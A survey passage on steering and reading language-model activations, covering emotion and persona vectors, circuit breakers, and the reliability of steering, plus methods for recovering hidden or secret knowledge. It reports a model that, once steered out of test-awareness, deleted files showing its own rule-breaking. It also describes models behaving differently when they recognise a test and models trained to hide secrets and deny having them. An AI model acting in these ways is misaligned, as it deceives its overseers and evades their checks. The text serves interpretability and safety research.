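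### Emotion, bias and a single fact

Emotion steering had a much larger effect, on a behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Zou and colleagues extracted vectors for six emotions from short scenarios that evoke an emotion without naming it. Adding the happiness vector to the 13-billion-parameter model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 percent, while adding the sadness vector left it at 0. Zou and colleagues compare this with people, who tend to comply more when they are in a good mood. Alternatively, the happiness vector might overlap with whatever direction the model uses to refuse, in which case mood would explain little of the effect.

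Steering the model away from racial bias had the unplanned but welcome effect of reducing gender bias too. When asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, the model wrote about a black woman 60 percent of the time. Subtracting a vector for racial stereotypes reduced this to 13 percent. It also reduced the share of patients described as women from 97 to 55 percent, and in another example it stopped the model from assuming that "she" must be the nurse.

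To edit a fact, Zou and colleagues had the model write sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, replaced "Paris" with "Rome", and extracted the difference as a vector. When they added this vector, the model placed the tower in Rome. It still placed the Louvre in Paris and inferred that the two landmarks were in different places, so the vector did not simply make the word "Rome" more likely everywhere. But they showed only a couple of examples, too few to tell whether the model would have worked out the other consequences of the move.

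A test on memorised text had a better control, a random vector. Subtracting a memorisation vector cut the share of famous quotes that the model completed word for word from 89 percent to 48 or 38 percent, depending on which texts the vector came from. The random vector left the share at 85 to 87 percent.

A later comparison of many behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), found that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest to amplify. Steering often failed on formatting rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel, which require planning. The distance between the two groups of activations did not predict how well a vector would steer. Ten examples were enough to find a direction, but with 100 or more, researchers could steer harder before the text became incoherent. However, amplifying a bad trait is easier than removing it, so success at amplifying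 a trait doesn't guarantee that steering can remove it.

### Persona vectors and circuit breakers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Software uses the description to generate responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of responses.

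Developers can use these vectors to watch for and limit character changes caused by training, such as emergent misalignment. A rise in a model's average score along a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning is a warning, and developers can subtract a multiple of the vector to lower the score. They would still have to check whether the model flatters people less.

Circuit breakers, a defence against harmful requests, grew out of another of the 2023 experiments. Zou and colleagues found a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90 percent accuracy. It stayed this accurate under attacks that got the model to comply, so the attacks apparently worked without making the model represent the requests as harmless. They then used the sign-dependent operation, which amplifies the existing reading, whether harmful or harmless.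 Under an automated attack, the model's refusal rate for harmful instructions rose from 16 to 83 percent, while it still followed 92 percent of harmless ones, down from 98.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) builds a defence of this kind into the weights. Training changes the model's activations on harmful text until they no longer resemble the original ones, which disrupts the model's ability to continue that text. The training also preserves the activations the model needs for other purposes. The paper compares this defence with a probe that reads the activations and halts the response when it detects harm. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that the original tests may have overestimated the defence's robustness.

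### Steering against awareness of being tested

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations, such as one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. Good behaviour there is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in a situation it believed was real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models often state this recognition in their output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, have also found it where models did not state it.

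Suppressing a model's representation of "this is a test" might therefore show how the model behaves without that representation. Of the uses of steering so far, this comes closest to changing a belief, because it targets what the model takes its situation to be.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early attempt from 2025. Anthropic used 14 vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers had labelled these directions with phrases such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, and used trial and error to find the strength that had the largest effect without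 garbling the text. The table compares the results with Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned acts, no steering | Misaligned acts, steered | Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
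| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the staged temptations, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Only some of the vectors led to misaligned acts, and most of those did so on 1 to 5 percent of prompts. Ten random directions from the autoencoder, applied at the same strength as the other autoencoder directions, produced no misaligned acts, so the strength of the disturbance alone probably did not cause them. This control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the random directions did not match their varying lengths.

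In one transcript, the model could delete files showing that it had broken company rules. Without steering, it refused and listed its reasons. After Anthropic subtracted a "testing" vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. It may have acted differently because it no longer represented the situation as a test. Anthropic also suggests that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning.

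The experiment is evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended on representations linked to testing. It does not show that the model was strategically hiding bad intentions, since, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly misbehaved by complying with harmful instructions and showed no sign of having aims of its own. The 8–9 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because it depends on the prompts and on how strongly the researchers steered the model.

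In a separate analysis, Anthropic tested whether the same representations matter without steering by measuring four of the autoencoder directions in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, stronger activity along these directions went with better behaviour, but the relationship was weak and explains at most a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

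Even the steered results have another possible explanation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a vector for evaluation awareness may overlap with a refusal direction. Subtracting the vector would then lower the refusal score too, so the model might comply more even if its view of the situation had no effect. It would mention testing less and behave less well, just as it would if one change caused the other.

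Anthropic considered a similar possibility and thought it less likely, partly because its prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct. This is only limited reassurance, because the happiness vector was derived from scenarios about emotions and still removed the model's refusals.

Later experiments used better controls. In April 2026, Anthropic reported steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The random vectors used as controls came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. It had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation, and no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for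 deception. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Steering can also make models talk more about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this by pushing the activations of open models towards "evaluation" on 1,000 prompts from the MASK benchmark. On the judging model's scale, the largest rise was about 1.5 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but only 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. These figures measure the models' outputs, which may not match their internal representations.

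Prompts may also be better than vectors at changing whether a model believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a particular marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering had less effect. Telling it that it was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. However, a denial that anyone is testing it could look suspicious to a model that was not built for research. Steering avoids that problem because it adds nothing to the text.

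### What a model says about risk and what it does

In the evaluation-awareness experiments, researchers hoped that a single change would affect both what the model said about its situation and how it acted. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption about risk-taking in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each model, they applied the same vector at the same strength during a questionnaire and during a separate task.

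In one task, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. In both, going further increases the reward and the risk of losing it. One questionnaire covers personality in general, and the other covers willingness to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues built their directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. They expressed each effect as a multiple of the spread from random directions and counted it only if it was above 3.5. The table gives the median for each group.

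| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions derived from descriptions of a person changed the models' self-descriptions but not their behaviour, even when the steering was stronger. One method of deriving these directions follows the procedure for persona vectors, so a developer who uses a persona vector to correct a model's character should test the model's actions as well as its self-descriptions. The result covers only risk-taking in fairly small models, and other traits may respond differently.

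Only the task instructions appeared to move both, and much of that effect was superficial. For example, an instruction to take maximum risks in a card game is also an instruction to pick large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such shortcut directions from the vectors, those derived from the instructions kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, while those derived from the model's own choices kept 74 percent. But the choice vectors were specific to the task and kept only 7 percent of their effect when the model switched to the other task, so calling them "risk-taking" vectors overstates what they represent.

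The directions that moved behaviour were almost perpendicular to those that moved self-report, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them. Adding one of each kind moved behaviour and self-report the same way in 91 percent of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-report direction moved them in opposite ways in 77 percent of cases. A model steered like this can describe itself as more cautious while taking greater risks, and an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would conclude that the steering had made it safer.

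## Checking what a steering intervention changed

A model that seems more honest after steering may believe something different, may now say what it believed all along, or may only sound more candid while making the same claims. A judge could rate it as more honest in any of these cases.

### Belief, report and style

Suppose a phone's battery lasts 8 hours. A sales assistant built on a language model believes the battery lasts 6 hours, but its instructions are to tell customers it lasts 10. The table shows how the assistant would answer if a steering vector changed only one thing.

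| What the vector changed | Neutral question about battery life | The same question from a customer | Full charges needed for 24 hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 hours | 10 hours | 4 |
| Belief | 8 hours | 10 hours | 3 |
| Report | 6 hours | 6 hours | 4 |
| Style | 6 hours | "Honestly, 10 hours" | 4 |

If steering changes what the assistant believes about the battery life, its neutral answer changes, and so does its answer about the number of charges, which depends on the battery life even though the question doesn't ask for it. If steering changes only what the assistant reports, its answer to the customer changes to match the neutral one, and the other answers stay the same. If steering changes only the style, only the wording changes. Of the three, only the change in reporting makes the assistant honest with customers, though still not truthful.

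The question about charges tests whether a vector has changed only the model's direct answers while the model still works from the old figure. In the risk-taking experiments, some vectors similarly changed how models described themselves but not what they chose. Researchers also need to repeat the neutral question with the vector applied. If a vector changes both belief and report, the assistant will tell everyone 8 hours. That answer would look like a lie if researchers compared it with the unsteered belief of 6 hours, even though the steered assistant is being honest.

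When a steering vector comes from text about lying, it is hard to rule out that it changes only the model's style. In *The Depth of Deception Steering*, Gupta (2026) asks whether such vectors shift a concept or only make a small set of deception-related words more or less likely. Gupta separates the part of the intervention that directly changes those words' probabilities at the output step from the part that works through later layers. If steering stops working when the direct part is removed, the vector was mostly changing vocabulary.

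### Effects that vary or reverse between inputs

A vector can work on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed this for Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the target behaviour, $y_+$, to the alternative, $y_-$:

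$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The study measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line for each question. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it does the opposite. If the slope is 2 on 60 questions and −1 on another 40, the average of 0.8 makes the vector look mildly effective. In several of the datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

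The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Many vectors worked better when the target answer had one letter rather than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the target answer, so balancing the training data does not remove the problem.

Steering vectors usually still worked when the system prompt or the user's message changed, though less well. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for honesty steering, which is most useful when a model behaves differently from how it did in the examples used to compute the vector.

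*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for signs in the training activations that steering would be unreliable, using Llama 2 and 36 datasets of the same kind. One useful sign was how closely the differences within contrast pairs agreed in direction, with steering more reliable on datasets where they agreed more. Suppose two pairs have differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their mean is (2, 0), the same as if both had been (2, 0), but neither difference points in that direction. The cosine similarity between each difference and the mean is only about 0.55, whereas it would be 1 if they pointed the same way.

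Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations separated cleanly along the vector. Two groups of activations can be far apart and still overlap if each is widely spread, so this finding is compatible with the earlier comparison of many behaviours, in which the distance between the groups did not predict success.

Researchers can check both signs before steering. Rewriting the training prompts is less likely to help. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard with the others.

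### Directions that detect a concept but do not promote it

Adding a direction that detects a concept well can suppress that concept, as Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. Unlike the reversals on single questions, this happened on average across inputs. They computed differences of means for individual attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found inverted directions for all five concepts they tried, including truthfulness. One direction in a Qwen model detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

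A thermostat behaves similarly, since warming its sensor makes the room colder. Nobody has shown that these heads belong to a corrective mechanism of that kind, but Torop and colleagues found signs of the reversal inside the models. Before the model generated any text, adding an ordinary vector raised the concept's score in later heads, while adding an inverted one lowered it. The sign of this change correctly classified 82 percent of 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted.

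Inference-Time Intervention is vulnerable to inverted vectors because it chooses heads by how well they detect a concept. Torop and colleagues reversed the steering direction for heads whose vectors lowered the later scores. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9 and 138 percent. The three exceptions all used the Qwen model. In one of them, which promoted truthfulness, the average score was 0.83 without steering, 0.91 with the original method and 0.86 with the reversals.

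Choosing which layer to steer by how well probes read it is also risky. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering of emotion at every layer of three models that accept text, audio and images. They measured reading by how well probes trained on audio or images worked on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, reading was best at layer 27, but steering was best at layer 20. The table shows how much a joy vector raised the probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the model's text.

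| Where they added the vector | Rise with the joy vector | Rise with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Layer 18 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues emphasise compares four layers with one. The gap between the two single layers is about sevenfold. With only 30 prompts, the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. A larger run found a rise of 0.19 at that layer.

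Layer 27 is the last layer of this model, counting from 0, so no later layer can process what a researcher adds there. Wang and colleagues also found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. By layer 27, the model's next word was largely fixed.

The two other models also had gaps, of 10 and 9 layers. In one, MiniCPM-o, the best reading layer came before the best steering layer. But the joy vector had no clear effect on that model even when added at four layers, so the position of its steering peak is weak evidence. Across the layers of each model, reading accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.36 to 0.55. Reading accuracy can therefore suggest which layers to try first, but researchers still have to test where steering works.

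### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* also measured how much control steering gives compared with simpler methods. Wu and colleagues had each method work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

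$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is 0 if any grade is 0, so a fluent passage about the bridge that ignores the instruction scores 0. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, alongside each method's AUROC at detecting the concepts.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
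| Fine-tuning with small adapters (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly worked best, and fine-tuning also outperformed every steering vector. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Torop and colleagues found the same split between reading and control in attention heads. With every steering method, answers became less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased. In the earlier of the two layers, steering too strongly eventually made even the concept less evident.

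The poor result for sparse autoencoders was partly due to how Wu and colleagues had selected the features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) instead chose features by their effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled the autoencoder's score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

The lead of prompting over all steering methods has gone too, at least on this benchmark's own score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas most steering methods push every token equally hard. They let the activation $h$ determine the strength of its own push:

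$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and training sets $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the steered activations match those that a successful prompt produces. When applied at every layer, the method scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting. Prompting was still better at making the larger model follow formatting instructions, with an accuracy of 85.7 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for the best steering method. Using a prompt and a vector together raised accuracy to 93.1 percent.

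*Does Steering Break Your Model?* then tested whether such gains remain when more side effects are counted. It compared 23 methods on the same two models. The table gives results for the smaller model, with all changes on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
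| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The full comparison also covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Some steering methods can now express the concept more strongly than the written prompt, but any that did so, on either model, also caused more side effects overall. The overall figure weights all side effects equally, and someone who needs a strong effect might accept more of them.

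A steering vector can also do more damage in settings it wasn't tuned for. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, difference of means produced the same gain in concept, but its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Testing only the intended effect would have missed this extra damage.

These benchmarks mostly cover topics and styles, and they use models from 2024, so their rankings may not hold for honesty. But the direct comparisons on dishonest and censored models also favoured prompting and fine-tuning over honesty vectors.

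### One vector, four tasks

Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which behaviour it produces, although people usually assume that a larger multiple produces more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector $v$ that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ produces only the behaviour for one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and adding $\alpha_2 v$ produces only the behaviour for another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

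The results contradict two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024: that the length of a vector along a concept's direction represents the concept's intensity, and that adding two concepts' vectors represents both concepts together. If $v$ represented only negative sentiment, doubling it should make the text gloomier without changing the task.

A network can respond in this way because its layers are not linear. Suppose a later layer takes the score $s$ along $v$ and computes

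$$f(s) = \max(0, s-1) - 2\max(0, s-2) + \max(0, s-3)$$

This equals 1 when $s$ is 2, and 0 when $s$ is at most 1 or at least 3. If $f$ triggers one behaviour and a shifted copy, $f(s-2)$, triggers another, then pushing the score to 2 produces only the first behaviour and pushing it to 4 produces only the second. Hewitt's vectors may rely on something more complicated, but this small calculation is enough to let one direction control two unrelated behaviours.

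A direction therefore can't be a concept by itself. Calling a vector "honesty" describes what it does at a certain layer, over a certain range of strengths and on certain inputs. Different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that perturbations perpendicular to a steering vector worked nearly as well, so successful steering does not identify a unique direction that the model uses for the concept.

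In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features to check whether each vector contained its concept. The feature labeled with the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence because the autoencoder's labels may be wrong. Wu and colleagues had already attributed part of sparse autoencoders' poor steering performance to shallow labels.

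One objection to Hewitt's experiments is that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt trained them to have these strange properties, much as people can search for an image that fools a classifier. A difference of means between honest and dishonest activations might behave more regularly. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural", which is a reasonable demand. But although the experiments show that such vectors exist, they don't measure how often ordinary steering vectors change their function with strength, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

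Linear methods can also be useful without the hypothesis being strictly true. A curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and similarly a vector can have a predictable effect over the range of strengths people use, as Bigelow and colleagues found for personas. Hewitt agrees that adding vectors and fitting linear probes often work, but objects to building safety arguments on the assumption that they must work.

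This defence is strong wherever people can measure the result, because they can rely on the measurement instead of the hypothesis. It is much weaker for latent knowledge, because people would have to assume that the vector does the same thing on questions they can't check as on the ones they tested.

### Controls for a careful test

When a vector appears to make a model more honest under pressure, researchers first need to know how much of the change any disturbance of the same size would cause. They can estimate this with random vectors of equal length, but a list of random numbers is a poor choice because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* instead shuffles the training examples between the positive and negative groups before taking the difference of means, which removes the concept but keeps the ordinary structure of the activations.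 Shuffling usually gives a shorter vector, so researchers should rescale it to match, and repeat the shuffle enough times to see how widely the effects vary.

Researchers should also test several strengths, including negative ones. If adding and subtracting the vector move the answers in the same direction, the vector may only be disrupting the model. Researchers should choose the final strength on a separate set of questions, as Wu and colleagues did, and report both the average effect and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. Given results like Hewitt's, they should not rely on a check at one strength to show what the vector does at another.

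The outputs should include open-ended answers, because a multiple-choice test only compares the scores of two tokens and can't reveal that the model has become incoherent or started evading questions. A judge who doesn't know which answers came from the steered model can record what each answer claims separately from how candid it sounds, to distinguish a change in what the model reports from a change in its style.

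Testing a steered model on unrelated tasks can show whether steering damaged it and whether the vector overlaps with other concepts, but one task is rarely enough. The joy vector made Qwen2.5-Omni noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text but did not lower its score on school mathematics, which was only 16 percent without steering and so had little room to fall. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed the gains or turned them into losses. This suggests that the vectors overlapped with other concepts, since a general disturbance should have a similar effect in either direction.

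Finally, researchers should compare the vector with a good prompt. On the smaller Gemma model, a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept raised the concept score by 0.96, while a fixed instruction raised it by only 0.77 and reduced relevance by nearly three times as much. Comparing steering with a careless prompt therefore makes steering look more useful than it is. When testing an honesty vector, researchers should tune the prompt as much as the vector and compare the two answer by answer. If the prompt brings out the same beliefs, people could have learned them without steering.

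## Recovering knowledge that a model does not state

Comparing the method with a good prompt is as important for reading activations as for steering them, because nobody needs activations to learn a fact that the model would state when asked. Researchers have looked for knowledge that questioning does not reveal, both in ordinary models that answer wrongly and in models trained to withhold something.

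### Correct answers that the output misses

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models know more facts than they express. They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $W$, a scoring method $S$ gets

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

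This is the share of correct–wrong pairs that $S$ puts in the right order. It resembles AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its activations does clearly better than every score that uses only its output probabilities.

They tried three output scores. Two use the probability that the model would write the answer, with and without a correction for length. For the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "True". The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", except the length-corrected one. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

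| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

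The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Asking the model to judge an answer always gave the best output score. The probe beat that score for every model and every type of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

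On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, because the samples often did not include the correct answer. Accuracy reached 32.0 percent when the researchers added the missing correct answers, but doing this in practice would require already knowing them.

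The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples of the same four types of question, while the model was asked for "True" without any training in judging answers. Fine-tuning the model to judge answers might narrow the gap. The probe may also have learned to recognise answers the model tends to give, since its positive examples were the model's own top answers. But such a probe would have ranked the never-sampled answers last, so this can't explain the most striking result.

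These models failed to produce an answer that they could partly recognise, but they were not concealing anything, so the problem is milder than the SmartVault's. Having to supply candidate answers is less of an obstacle in the SmartVault case, because "Is the diamond in the vault?" has only two possible answers. The method would still need labelled training questions.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar gap for economic statistics. A linear model fitted to a language model's activations, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated these statistics better than the language model's written answers, particularly the less common ones. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

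### How much activations add to the output

A probe that predicts whether an answer is right may mostly be reading the model's confidence, which its output probabilities already reveal. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3 percent of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The amount left depended on the model's architecture and training.

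Other recent comparisons with strong baselines also found small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to the output signals raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were 0.004 or less on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, but the baseline there was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with features of the prompt, such as the category of the question, and found that activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points. It suggests that the gain is small because correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. The model itself determines whether it refuses, however, so its activations must carry that information.

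These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who ranked candidate answers to the same question instead of classifying single answers to many questions. A model's uncertainty about an answer can indicate that the answer is probably wrong, even if the model doesn't encode the right one.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, as happened to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions and used it to pick answers in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the original version, they reported gains over the model's own output of up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, and concluded that models represent correctness but fail to use it when they answer.

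The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. According to its new abstract, the direction did worse than the model's own lettered answers except on TruthfulQA. This revised conclusion is more reliable than the original one.

The baseline probably explains the reversal. Armstrong and colleagues originally scored each candidate answer separately, by the probability the model assigned to its wording after the question, without showing it the options together. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got only 46 percent of the ARC science questions right this way. Listing all the options and asking for a letter lets the model compare them. The original baseline measured how likely the model was to write certain words, which is a poor guide to the answer it would give if asked. The Llama 2 results on TruthfulQA had the same weakness, since asking for ratings recovered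 most of what standard scoring missed.

The TruthfulQA exception is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The direction behind the largest gains was derived from 50 of the benchmark's own questions, and a direction derived from science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on the benchmark. The first direction may reflect common features of TruthfulQA's correct answers, such as caution. In the original version, the direction also failed to improve accuracy on trivia questions. When a model wrote five answers to each question and the direction was used to choose one, accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7 percent.

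### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied deliberate concealment. The quirky models gave wrong answers in one context, while these models use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. There are three families:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- The side-constraint model obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
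- The user-gender models answer as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, and deny knowing the user's gender.

Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them new tasks that require the secret. The models did about as well as an ordinary model with the secret written in its prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret, with or without help from an elicitation method. Some methods used activations. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest. Sparse autoencoders were used to list the most distinctive directions active at the time. A third method added random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment. Other methods controlled only the text the model had to continue.

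When the auditor saw ordinary conversations, the logit lens and the autoencoders usually improved its guesses. The same readings from a model without the secret mostly did not help, so the information came from what the secret-keeping models had learned. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, reading activations still helped with the side-constraint and user-gender models, but the best text-only methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on both. Adding noise did little, and nearly every method failed on the Taboo models.

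Overall, the most effective methods needed no access to activations. Reading activations worked better than asking directly but did not beat the better prompting methods. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret, in which case its activations contain nothing about the secret to read at that moment. This limits any method that reads activations, including truth probes, which the study did not test. The SmartVault's predictor is a more favourable case because it has to take account of the theft to predict the video.

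An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for the methods that read activations. The researchers had trained the Taboo and user-gender models on little besides their secrets, which left traces of the secrets in the models' activations all the time. When the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat data, these methods lost their advantage on Taboo. Other tests on narrowly trained models may be too easy for the same reason.

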